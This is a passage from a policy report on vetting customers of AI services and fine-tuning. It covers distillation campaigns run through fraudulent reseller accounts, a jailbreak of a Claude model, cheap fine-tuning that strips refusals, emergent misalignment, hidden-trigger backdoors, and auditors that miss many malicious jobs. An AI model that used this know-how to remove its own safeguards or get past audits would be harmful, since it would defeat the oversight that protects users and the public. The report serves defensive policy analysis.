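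Developers sometimes loosen access rules for biology tools. On November 17, 2026, Google stopped requiring an access request for AlphaGenome, its model that predicts the effects of changes in DNA, and made it available to any Google Cloud project. Google gave no reason in its release notes. It may have judged that the model isn't dangerous, and vetting customers for a harmless tool wastes money and annoys researchers.

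### Watching customers after approval

Anthropic can normally inspect what customers do on its own service, but it sees less when another company hosts the model. Amazon and Google run Claude for their own cloud customers, and under Anthropic's terms, Anthropic doesn't normally have access to those customers' prompts or the model's answers. The cloud company, which did not build the model, then has to notice misuse.

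For safety, Anthropic may keep and review prompts and answers from what its terms call Covered Models, even if a customer's contract promises no retention. This also applies to customers on cloud platforms, whose data Anthropic processes on their behalf under a data-processing agreement.

This is the nearest AI equivalent to a bank's monitoring of an account. It also burdens honest customers. For example, a law firm that chose a no-retention contract to protect its clients must give up that protection to use a Covered Model.

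Google faces a related problem with resellers, who may serve thousands of people through one cloud project. Since November 11, 2026, resellers have been able to label each request with an anonymous code for the end user. If a reseller assigns the codes honestly, Google can act against one user without cutting off the whole project. But a dishonest reseller could invent codes, and in either case Google still wouldn't know who the users are.

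### The 24,000 fraudulent accounts

The accounts that Anthropic reported in February 2026 belonged to campaigns to copy Claude's abilities through distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. Developers often distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but Anthropic's terms forbid competitors from doing this with Claude.

Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese companies. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, mostly on coding and the use of software tools. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, accounted for over 3.4 million. DeepSeek accounted for just over 150,000, but some of its prompts, which had Claude grade answers or write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, were especially useful for training.

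The accounts averaged roughly 700 exchanges each, which an ordinary business could easily reach. Moonshot, however, used only hundreds of accounts, so they must have averaged more than 3,000 exchanges each. To stop the whole operation, a per-account limit would have had to be so low that it also caught many honest customers.

Anthropic instead looked for connections between accounts. It compared internet addresses, technical details of the requests and signs of shared computing infrastructure. Other companies confirmed some of its findings. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent matching traffic at coordinated times. Request data led Anthropic to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot.

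Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. The timing of the requests matched MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. The switch gave Anthropic more evidence, but it also suggests that the accounts still worked well enough to be worth redirecting.

Anthropic has good data on how many accounts it identified and what they sent. Linking those accounts to a particular company takes more inference, and outsiders can't check the link because the records are private. Anthropic also competes with the three companies and used the announcement to argue for export controls on chips. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the allegations. A separate complaint from OpenAI gives the allegations some support. According to Just Security, OpenAI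 told a House of Representatives committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect its models' answers.

These campaigns used Claude without fine-tuning it, so they are limited evidence about a fine-tuning service. Copying a model takes a great many answers, and the volume and repetition helped Anthropic notice the campaigns. Someone who wants to remove a model's safeguards may need only one account and one training file. That would leave far fewer connections to trace, and the seller would have to catch the problem in the file or in the finished model.

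### Resold access

The Chinese companies reached Claude through commercial resellers, known as proxy services. A reseller opens many accounts under false pretenses and sells access to customers whom the developer wouldn't accept. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. It spread requests across Anthropic's own service and outside cloud platforms, so no single seller saw all of them. When Anthropic banned one account, the network replaced it with another.

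The network also mixed the copying with unrelated requests from other customers, which made the traffic look more natural, much as a launderer might mix criminal cash with a busy restaurant's takings. Some people whose requests came through a fraudulent account may therefore have had harmless purposes, such as getting help with homework.

Resellers get past identity checks the same way Da Ying Sze's stand-ins did at TD Bank, so checking names more carefully helps only if stand-ins are scarce or expensive.

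As a rough estimate, if every account needed a different person with a valid ID and a selfie, and a reseller paid each person $50, 24,000 accounts would cost $1.2 million, or 7.5 cents for each of the 16 million exchanges. The reseller would have to pay again after each ban. A large AI company could afford this, but the price would discourage most individuals, and recruiting thousands of people would make the scheme harder to hide.

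The accounts most often exploited came through Anthropic's routes for education, security research and startups, and Anthropic has since tightened verification on all three. Developers create such routes to support particular groups, but the benefits also give impostors a reason to pose as students or security researchers. A trusted-access program therefore needs better checks than ordinary service does.

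Anthropic also shares technical signs of these campaigns with other AI developers, cloud companies and the authorities. American banks can do something similar under section 314(b). Such sharing is valuable because the resellers use several platforms, and activity that looks harmless to one company may be obviously suspicious once two compare records.

Developers also publish threat reports about other accounts they have banned but, like enforcement cases, these cover only some of the misuse.

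### Which of the four questions AI developers ask

Each developer asks some of the questions that a bank would, but the checks belong to different products. The table sets them out.

| Check | Who are you? | Who stands behind you? | Is your purpose legitimate? | Does your later conduct match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's business verification | Yes, from company records and documents | Owners not mentioned | Asks about activities or intended use | Not part of the check |
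| OpenAI's identity verification | Yes, from a government ID and sometimes a selfie | No | No | No |
| Anthropic's rule on China | Location | Excludes subsidiaries of Chinese companies | No | Anthropic traced some violators from their use |
| Anthropic's Covered Models | No | No | No | Yes, Anthropic may keep and review prompts and answers |
| Google's Fairwind Program | Yes, through a background check | No ownership test specified | Yes, limited to defensive security work | Yes, the customer must track employees' use |

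Developers ask most consistently about identity and least consistently about ownership. Fairwind comes closest to covering all four questions, because Google looks into an organization's past and restricts which of its teams may use the model. But Fairwind also has the fewest customers to check, and a background check that suits a few hundred security companies would be slow and expensive to run on everyone who wants to fine-tune a Flash model.

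OpenAI asks a business to describe its activities or intended use, but OpenAI's instructions don't mention contacting anyone who could confirm the answer. If a customer wants to train a model on virology data, an AI developer could call a biosafety officer about them, as DNA manufacturers can. But for many legitimate customers, such as a two-person software company, there is nobody comparable to call.

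Developers seem to ask customers fewer questions for ordinary fine-tuning than for trusted access. Google requires a background check and an approved use for access to its cyber models, but its instructions for training Gemini don't include a requirement to state a purpose. This may be reasonable if the models available for fine-tuning are too weak to be dangerous even without safeguards. A developer has to make that judgment again each time it makes a more capable model available.

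### Missing figures

No leading developer seems to publish how many customers apply for verification or trusted access, how many it refuses, how often it makes mistakes or what the checks cost. Anthropic's 24,000 accounts, which its checks missed and its monitoring later caught, aren't enough to calculate a false negative rate. That rate also depends on how many impostors Anthropic turned away at the start and how many it has never found.

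More is public about the older regimes, including BIS's processing times and GAO's figures on what banks spend. A developer could release similar numbers without revealing how its checks work. It could also hire testers to apply as fake companies and publish the share that got through, as researchers have done with banks and DNA suppliers.

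## Government attempts to control who may use AI models

In January 2024 the US government proposed requiring cloud companies to identify their foreign customers, much as banks do, but the proposal seems to have stalled. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep two of its models from all foreigners, including those living in the United States.

### Identifying the customers of cloud companies

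The 2024 proposal, from BIS, covered companies that rent out computing power on which customers can run software of their choice. According to Akin's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), these companies would have had to collect each customer's name, address and contact details, the means and source of payment, and the IP addresses the customer used to access the account. They would also have had to identify beneficial owners and make sure that foreign resellers did the same.

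A company would have had to verify a foreign customer's identity before opening an account, but generally not an American's, unless a foreign owner joined later or the customer resold part of the account abroad. Someone abroad posing as an American might therefore have gained access easily, as GAO's investigators did with their fictitious domestic company.

Cloud companies would also have had to report to Commerce when a foreign customer's work could result in a large AI model that might help with cyberattacks. If a customer signed up for something harmless and then changed its plans, the company would have had to report the change. Each year, companies would have had to tell Commerce how often they had failed to verify a customer.

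The Commerce Department could have exempted a company from the identification rules if the company had a good enough program for detecting and deterring abuse. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was evidently willing to accept good monitoring in place of identity checks.

The proposal might not have covered ordinary fine-tuning. BIS's definition required that customers be able to run their own software on the service, and a customer who uploads a training file to OpenAI can't do that. Fine-tuning an existing model also takes much less computing than training a large one from scratch.

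Both parties have supported customer checks. President Trump ordered them on January 19, 2021, the last full day of his first term, and President Biden extended them to foreign resellers in 2023. Comments on BIS's proposed rule closed in April 2024, but BIS doesn't appear to have issued a final rule, and Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. A bill introduced in June 2026, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies report suspected misuse to Commerce voluntarily, according to *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). Voluntary reporting would be much weaker than the duty BIS proposed.

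BIS has added customer checks to some of its chip rules. Under one rule (Federal Register, 2026), a condition for certain chip exports to China is that the recipient runs "rigorous" know-your-customer checks to prevent unauthorized remote access, which makes the foreign buyer partly responsible for enforcing an American control.

### Renting what a customer may not buy

For years, American export rules stopped Chinese companies from buying advanced chips but not from renting time on them in other countries. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require a license for remote use too. The House of Representatives passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026).

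The *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), as printed in the Congressional Record, defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network, if the Commerce Secretary decides that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The bill covers "reckless, or negligent" access, a lower standard than the "knowledge" that much of export law requires, but it doesn't change the standard for criminal liability. It also doesn't specify which items or customers would need a license, so BIS would have to write those rules afterward.

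In March the bill was in the Senate Banking Committee, and the Senate does not appear to have passed it since. An earlier version stalled in the Senate after the House passed it in 2024. Like the DNA screening bills, the current bill will expire in January 2027 unless the Senate passes it first.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) partly got around the problem with its November 2026 rule on data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies. The rule controls the sale and later use of the chips, which BIS already had the power to regulate. Data centers must look into their customers' direct and indirect owners, according to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from November 19 to get a license.

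The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people. A data center that relies on this exemption therefore has to know who owns its customer and what the customer is computing. The rule would rarely affect an ordinary fine-tuning job, which needs far fewer chips than the threshold of roughly 760 Nvidia H100s.

### Eighteen days without Fable

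On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before any foreign person could use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, which it had released days earlier. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), the company had about 90 minutes to comply. It couldn't check customers' nationality in that time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

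The government acted after Amazon researchers bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and write code demonstrating how to exploit them. Anthropic replied that weaker models already on sale, including GPT-5.5, could do the same. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated.

BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, defended the order before a House committee in July, saying it was based on the government's own evaluation of the danger of spreading the model, according to S&P Global (2026). A senior official quoted in FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* blamed Anthropic's response to problems with the release.

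The government had some reason for caution even if this jailbreak achieved little. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. If Fable's safeguards were all that kept ordinary customers from similar abilities, one successful bypass could be a sign that more serious ones were possible. But the government has not published its evaluation, so outsiders can't tell whether it found anything more serious than Amazon did.

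On June 26 Lutnick let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5, but Fable remained off. Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the exemption explicitly covered those organizations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Four days later Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable worldwide (Fortune, 2026).

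Anthropic had promised to look for security risks, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on standards for future releases. It also added a filter that blocked the reported bypass more than 99 percent of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Commerce kept the right to bring back the license requirement and did not specify what would justify doing so.

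The episode in effect tested whether a large AI developer can suddenly sort its customers by nationality. Anthropic could not do it in 90 minutes, which is unsurprising, but Fable stayed off for Americans too for the whole 18 days, which is more informative. Anthropic's existing ban on Chinese companies didn't help, because a customer's location and corporate owner don't establish the user's citizenship.

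But the experiment doesn't prove such sorting is impossible. Anthropic was negotiating an end to the order and had little reason to build a system it might need for only a few weeks. Reddie also suggests a complete shutdown may have served a political purpose. Other developers, especially those that sell only to businesses, might have more information about their customers.

The June 26 exemption avoided the problem by requiring Anthropic to check whether each user worked for an organization on the list, instead of establishing the user's nationality.

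### Is an answer an export?

The order took the form of an "is informed" letter, a private notice that tells a company it now needs a license for a particular kind of export. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Commerce often uses such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to specific Chinese buyers, and may publish a broader rule later. The letters are quick partly because, unlike license applications, they don't need review by other departments. Kessler confirmed that this one hadn't gone through that review.

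Lutnick relied on two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets BIS require a license when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The other allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Mayer Brown accepts that Mythos's reported abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But the first power is limited to certain countries, and the order also covered people elsewhere, such as a Canadian accountant in Toronto.

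The government also needed the concept of a deemed export to cover foreigners inside the United States. If an engineer in Boston gives controlled source code to a French colleague in the same office, the law treats this as an export to France. The rule applies only to a "release" of technology or source code, so the dispute is about whether Claude's answer to a prompt counts as such a release.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that access to Fable probably isn't an export. A user sees the model's answer but never its weights or code, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote in 2016 that potential access alone to technology is not a release.

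Commerce had also told cloud companies for years that similar services were not exports. In 2009 BIS advised that a company renting out computing power is not the exporter of data that its customer produces and sends abroad. In 2011 it added that such a company needs no deemed-export license for foreign technical staff who can access customers' controlled data. In 2014 it said that letting customers use a program online without downloading it is not an export of software. Latham & Watkins cautions that each opinion addressed a particular set of facts and that BIS never meant them as complete rules for cloud computing.

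The government could reply that a model's answers reveal more than an ordinary program's output does, because a competitor can train its own model on them, a practice called distillation. The Chinese campaigns to copy Claude make this a serious argument. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds with a comparison to compiled software, the form of a program that a computer runs. An expert can partly reconstruct the source code from compiled software, but giving it to a foreigner in the United States is still not a deemed export. Distillation also takes a great many answers, so it could justify limits on bulk use, but it is a poor reason to stop someone from asking a single question.

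Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested another theory, that some individual answers are controlled technology. An answer that explained how to make a restricted weapon part might qualify, and the user would clearly have received it. Lutnick's letter didn't rely on this theory, since it controlled the models as a whole and didn't identify any dangerous answers.

The Remote Access Security Act also weakens the government's position. Its sponsors wanted a new law because, they told the House, existing export controls did not apply to remote access. Legislators can be wrong about the law, and Congress sometimes clarifies a power that an agency already has. But on the published rules, the critics seem to have the better legal argument, however dangerous the models are.

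Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the order. The company had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and had built its platform on the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access. Its lawyer, quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), said the case was about whether an agency can cut off commercial AI without warning, evidence or process. No court has settled that question, and the government could try to cut off access again.

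The November chip rule also leaves this question open. It narrows BIS's old position on cloud computing but does not fully reverse it, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley.

### Officials choose the first customers

OpenAI accepted similar limits without a government order. On June 26 it released GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the Trump administration had approved, about 20 at first, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). OpenAI said this should not become the long-term default and that it expected a wider release within weeks.

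Under an executive order of June 2, developers may give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. But Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't take part, so a developer that declines risks BIS using those tools against it.

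In July, CNBC reported, based on two unnamed people, that the government was deciding who could join Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's similar Daybreak program. In *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, Constantin (2026) writes that the approvals went through a program called Gold Eagle and that the White House described participation as voluntary.

Officials who approve access to a model, like those who license exports, can draw on intelligence and have no sale to lose. A developer or exporter vetting its own customers lacks these advantages. But an exporter can apply for a license under published rules, whereas the criteria for early access to a model are not public. Representative Lori Trahan complained that officials were choosing companies with "No law. No process. No oversight." A hospital left off the list may not know whether it failed a security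 check or was never considered.

Access has widened since the summer because organizations can now apply for Mythos 5.2. It is unclear whether officials still approve each participant. The arrangement seems to rest on the executive order and agreements with individual companies rather than on a law.

### What a developer would need to know in advance

A developer that sells fine-tuning could receive an order like the one Anthropic received. Officials feared that users would get around Fable's safeguards, and fine-tuning can remove safeguards altogether. No model that customers can now fine-tune is as capable as Mythos, but a future one could be.

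The various measures would require a developer or cloud company to know different things about its customers.

| Measure | What the company would have to know |
|---|---|
| Cloud proposal, 2024 | Whether the customer is foreign, who the beneficial owners are, how the customer pays, and whether a foreign customer is training a large model |
| Order to Anthropic, June 12, 2026 | Whether each user is an American citizen or lawful permanent resident, or whether an organization is incorporated in the United States |
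| Exemption, June 26, 2026 | Whether the organization is on the government's list and whether the user works there |
| Chip rule, November 2026 | Where the customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, and how much computing the customer uses |

Nationality is harder to establish than identity. The June order would not have restricted a woman with an Indian passport if she were a permanent resident of the United States. OpenAI may request a copy of a user's passport, but that wouldn't show whether she was a permanent resident, so the developer would have to ask about her immigration status. Banks face the same question under FinCEN's latest proposal. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality.

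Collecting these facts should be easier for fine-tuning than for a public chatbot. A developer has fewer fine-tuning customers than chatbot users, and most of those customers are probably organizations. The developer can also pause a training job while it checks the customer, and can switch off one customer's tuned model while leaving the others running.

The customer's own users are a bigger difficulty. A hospital may let 5,000 employees use its tuned model, and a software company may build one into a product for the public. If an order applied to every user, the developer would need to know each user's nationality or rely on the customer to check it. A list of approved organizations would work well for the hospital but not for the software company, whose users are not its employees.

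### Sending tuned weights abroad

In hosted fine-tuning, the weights stay on the seller's machines, and BIS's older opinions on cloud services suggest that providing such a service isn't an export. If the seller let a foreign customer download the tuned weights, the case for calling the transfer an export would be much stronger. The 2014 opinion depended on customers not downloading the software, and *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that access to weights is probably a release of technology. Rozenshtein calls the weights "the actual technology item itself".

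BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) directly controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The rule also treated it as a red flag if a cloud company trained an advanced model for the American subsidiary of a foreign company and then handed over the weights, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), the cloud company was supposed to ask whether the customer meant to export the model, because it could otherwise have been liable for helping to break the law.

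BIS never enforced the rule. It announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule and formally did so in November 2026, which also removed the export classification for model weights, as Morrison Foerster notes.

An American seller that sends tuned weights to a hospital in Canada today is probably exporting something, but it probably doesn't need a license. It would need one if, for example, BIS sent it an "is informed" letter or the recipient were on the Entity List. Export rules generally exempt software that is already widely available. But a customer's private changes to an open-weight model are not public, so it is uncertain whether the exemption would cover the tuned version.

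## What a provider can detect in a fine-tuning job

A DNA manufacturer checks the ordered sequence as well as the customer, so it may still stop a dangerous order from an impostor with perfect identity documents. An AI developer that hosts fine-tuning can likewise examine both the training file and the finished model. In the most realistic experiment so far, an automated auditor caught a little over half of malicious jobs when it used both, but less than a quarter when it used either alone.

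### Ten examples for twenty cents

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, measured how little training it takes to undo a model's refusals. They used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful requests paired with compliant answers, for less than $0.20. They gave the model 330 other harmful instructions and had GPT-4 score the answers. The share with the worst score rose from 1.8 to 88.8 percent. For a small Llama 2 model, it rose from 0.3 to 50 percent.

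A separate experiment used Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of harmless everyday instructions. Training on Alpaca raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 5.5 to 31.8 percent, and training on Dolly raised it from 4.5 to 23.9 percent. GPT-3.5 Turbo is long out of date, but the effect makes it harder to tell an honest customer's model from an attacker's.

### Narrow training, broad effects

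Fine-tuning can also cause harm unrelated to refusals. In an experiment first reported in 2025, researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained unmentioned security flaws. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then gave harmful or hostile answers, such as the claim that AI should enslave humans, to 20 percent of a set of unrelated questions. The original GPT-4o never gave such answers. The rate was about 50 percent for GPT-4.1, which OpenAI and Microsoft still let some customers fine-tune.

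The researchers call this emergent misalignment. The affected models usually still refused openly harmful requests, so a provider that tested only refusals would have missed the change.

Later work suggests that the effect is less common than it first seemed. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models and found a consistent effect in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. They also point out that the 20 percent figure comes from eight questions that the original researchers picked because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6 percent.

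Schreiber and Goldstein found that the models learned the coding task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven affected training runs, stopping early prevented the misalignment and kept at least 90 percent of the new skill. Betley and colleagues doubt that early stopping would work, based on their tests of a 32-billion-parameter model. If Schreiber and Goldstein are right, a host could prevent many accidents by limiting how long a job runs, without detecting anything.

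However, a provider shouldn't assume that its smaller models are safe. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) covers eight open-weight models and 13 training datasets and finds no clear link between a model's size and its susceptibility.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also make a model give misaligned answers. *Position* (2026) describes a model that did so in 54 of 918 coherent replies (5.9 percent) after training on a dataset of aesthetic preferences. Another team had found a rate of 4 percent after training on deliberately bad code.

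### Why there is no list of dangerous training data

A DNA sequence encodes the same protein no matter who orders it, so screening software can compare each order with a list of known dangerous sequences. Disguised orders and redesigned toxins have nevertheless got past this screening.

The effect of a training example depends on the rest of the file and on the model. One of Betley and colleagues' control experiments used the same insecure code as the main experiment, but the user in each example had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. The model did not become broadly misaligned, yet a list that banned the code would have treated both files alike.

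A filter that checked only for harmful requests would cause a similar problem. A company that wants its model to refuse more firmly might upload a file full of questions about weapons, and the filter would delay the job. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, trained pairs of models on identical harmful requests, with compliant answers in one file and refusals in the other. The two kinds of training changed the models' weights in clearly different ways.

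Deleting suspicious items doesn't guarantee a safe file either, because a file can do harm even if no single line in it looks harmful. In an experiment described in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a misaligned version of GPT-4.1 wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers removed every sequence containing any of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Training on the remaining sequences could still make another model misaligned. Few customers could exploit this, since they would probably need a misaligned model of the same type to write the data.

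An AI developer has one advantage over a DNA manufacturer, which can't make a virus to find out whether it is dangerous. The developer can train the model and test it before giving the customer access. Testing measures the effect of the training directly, so the developer doesn't have to infer it from the training file.

### Filters and forecasts

Providers run classifiers on training files and reject those with too much harmful content, according to *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025). In 2023, Qi and colleagues uploaded 100 plainly harmful examples to OpenAI, and its filter stopped none of them. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to judge the same examples, it gave all 100 the worst score, so a stricter filter was possible. OpenAI may have adopted one since. Researchers have also shown that a malicious customer can defeat checks on training data.

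Ordinary filters look for toxic text, so they miss harmless-looking examples that weaken a model's refusals. *DataShield* (2026) proposes a filter that estimates how far each example would push the model toward complying with requests. This estimate is closer to what a provider needs to know, which is how an example affects the model.

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tried to predict the effect of a whole training file before training. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and used multiple-choice questions to measure 16 kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and flattery. In their method, an AI agent reads part of the file, and another step rates how strongly and broadly the file pushes a model toward misbehavior. A statistical formula combines these ratings with how common the behavior is and how prone the model already was to it.

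The researchers tested the method on held-out datasets and on five models stronger than those used to fit the formula. When the behavior had increased in half of the test cases, the method classified 69.7 percent of all cases correctly. When the researchers simply asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 for a prediction, the models were right in 48.8 and 51.0 percent of cases, about the same as chance.

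Forecasts that are 70 percent accurate are too unreliable for a provider to use to reject files automatically. If the error rate were the same for harmful and harmless cases, the forecasts would wrongly flag about 30 percent of the harmless ones, and checking a harmless file for all 16 behaviors would produce nearly five false alarms on average. The forecasts could still help a provider choose which files to read closely. They also helped identify bad examples that OpenAI's fine-tuning filter had missed.

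### Testing the finished model

The simplest safety test is to send the tuned model harmful requests and count how many it answers. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) tested this on eight malicious and five harmless fine-tunes of OpenAI's models. An AI auditor that could only run a standard set of 330 harmful requests caught 19.4 percent of the malicious jobs, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. Some of the models misbehaved only on requests of a particular form, which the standard test didn't include.

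Testing for emergent misalignment requires open-ended questions and a threshold for how many misaligned answers are too many. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) uses 72 questions and raises an alarm when more than 6 percent of the usable answers are misaligned. Before fine-tuning, about 1.4 percent of a model's answers are misaligned. If all 72 answers are usable, five misaligned answers trigger the alarm but four do not, so a single answer can change the result.

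*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* measures eight behaviors separately and finds that a low overall rate can hide a large change in one of them. A provider could set a limit for each behavior, but each additional limit would raise the chance of a false alarm.

### Signs inside the model

A host also has the model's weights and can look for traces of harmful training in them. Researchers usually report how well a detection method works as a ranking score, which is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen harmful model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect.

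*CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) describes a method that runs 10 to 30 prompts through the original and tuned models and compares their internal activity. The method scored 1.0 even when only 1 percent of the training examples were harmful, with an expected false alarm rate below 2.5 percent. However, the main tests used a model with only half a billion parameters. When Bao and colleagues tried the method on models with seven or eight billion, it scored between 0.66 and 0.73. They were promoting a rival method and had to adapt CANARY to their own tests, so their result may not be conclusive, but the gap is large.

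TRACE tests for harmful fine-tuning by subtracting the original weights from the tuned ones and comparing the difference with those of reference models trained on known harmful and harmless data. It scored between 0.91 and 1.0 in the main tests. The provider doesn't need to see the customer's data or query the model, so the method could suit a hospital that can't let outsiders read its records.

TRACE scored 0.23, worse than guessing, on models that turned harmful only in response to a hidden trigger. It reached 0.72 only after the researchers added reference models with the same kind of trigger. The method thus depends on a collection of known attacks, much as sequence screening depends on a list of known pathogens.

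### Auditors that use the data and the model

Egler and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, to audit fine-tuning jobs. The auditor could read the training file, question the model before and after training, write code, and tailor the standard safety test to what it found in the file. With all these tools, it caught 56.2 percent of malicious jobs at a 1 percent false alarm rate, compared with 23.1 percent when it could only read the file. It caught each of the eight kinds of attack at least some of the time.

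The 1 percent false alarm rate is less certain than the detection rate. It comes from one false alarm in 100 audits of only five harmless models, which are too few to represent the variety of honest customers. A threshold strict enough to avoid that false alarm would have cut the detection rate to 6.2 percent.

A simpler auditor, which could only read the file and question the two models, caught 20.3 percent and cost about $1 per job, less than 1 percent of the $120 that the average training job in the study cost. The study also tested a further auditor that reviewed the results of ten simple audits and did its own investigation. This combination caught 49.4 percent with no false alarms and, at $1 per simple audit, would cost more than $10 per job.

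Another approach is to make the tuned model describe what it has learned. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on to do this, using about 600 models with known behaviors. They tested it on nine models with covert harmful training and counted a success if any of five guesses about a model's hidden behavior was right. The average success rate was 57.8 percent. Because all nine models were harmful, this figure doesn't show how often the add-on would wrongly flag an honest customer's model. In a different test, of whether models were hiding their abilities, 15.8 percent of answers from models that weren't hiding them wrongly reported that they were.

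The table compares the methods. Their figures come from different models and attacks, so small differences mean little.

| Method | What it examines | Detection | False alarms | Cost or work per job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, forecast | Training file | 69.7% of cases classified correctly | About 30%, if errors fall evenly | An AI agent reads 100–200 examples, followed by several ratings |
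| Egler and colleagues, standard safety test | Tuned model | 19.4% | 1% | 330 requests, with scoring |
| Egler and colleagues, simple auditor | File and both models | 20.3% | 1% | About $1 |
| Egler and colleagues, auditor with all tools | File and both models | 56.2% | 1% | More than $1 |
| Egler and colleagues, ten simple audits and a review | File and both models | 49.4% | None in the test | More than $10 |
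| Parekh, CANARY | Internal activity of both models | Ranking score 1.0; 0.66–0.73 in the retest | Below 2.5% in the original tests | 10–30 prompts through each model |
| Bao and colleagues, TRACE | Weights of both models | Ranking score 0.91–1.0; 0.23 for hidden triggers | Depends on the threshold | A comparison of weights, once the reference models exist |
| Shenoy and colleagues, add-on | Tuned model's own description | 57.8% | Not measurable from nine harmful models | A fixed set of questions, once the add-on exists |

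### What happens to the jobs that raise an alarm

Suppose a provider receives 10,000 training jobs a year, ten of them malicious, and uses the auditor with all its tools. The provider would catch five or six of the ten and hold up about 100 honest jobs. If a person spent two hours reviewing each held job at $60 an hour, as in the earlier DNA example, the reviews would cost about $12,700, or $1.27 for every job received. The four or five malicious jobs that would still get through are therefore a stronger objection to auditing than its cost.

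Some fine-tuning jobs from honest customers would deserve a closer look. In Egler and colleagues' study, one model fine-tuned for a harmless purpose had learned Kashmiri, a language with little training data, and occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests. A provider can correctly flag a model as unsafe even when the customer meant no harm, just as DNA screening can flag a legitimate virologist's order.

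A fine-tuning provider can also try to repair the model by adding examples of safe behavior to the training data. When Qi and colleagues added 100 such examples to a file of 100 harmful ones, the rate of worst-scoring answers fell from 91.8 to 23 percent. Adding 500 to the harmless Alpaca data lowered the rate from 31.8 to 19.7 percent. Both models remained much less safe than the original, so a provider would have to test a repaired model again before releasing it.

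## Which features carry over to fine-tuning

Egler and colleagues' best auditor missed more than two in five malicious training jobs, so fine-tuning providers have good reason to check their customers too. Researchers have proposed several ways to vet people who use AI, mostly borrowed from banks and DNA manufacturers. Few of these proposals focus on fine-tuning, and some features of the older regimes suit it much better than others.

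### What the proposals borrow

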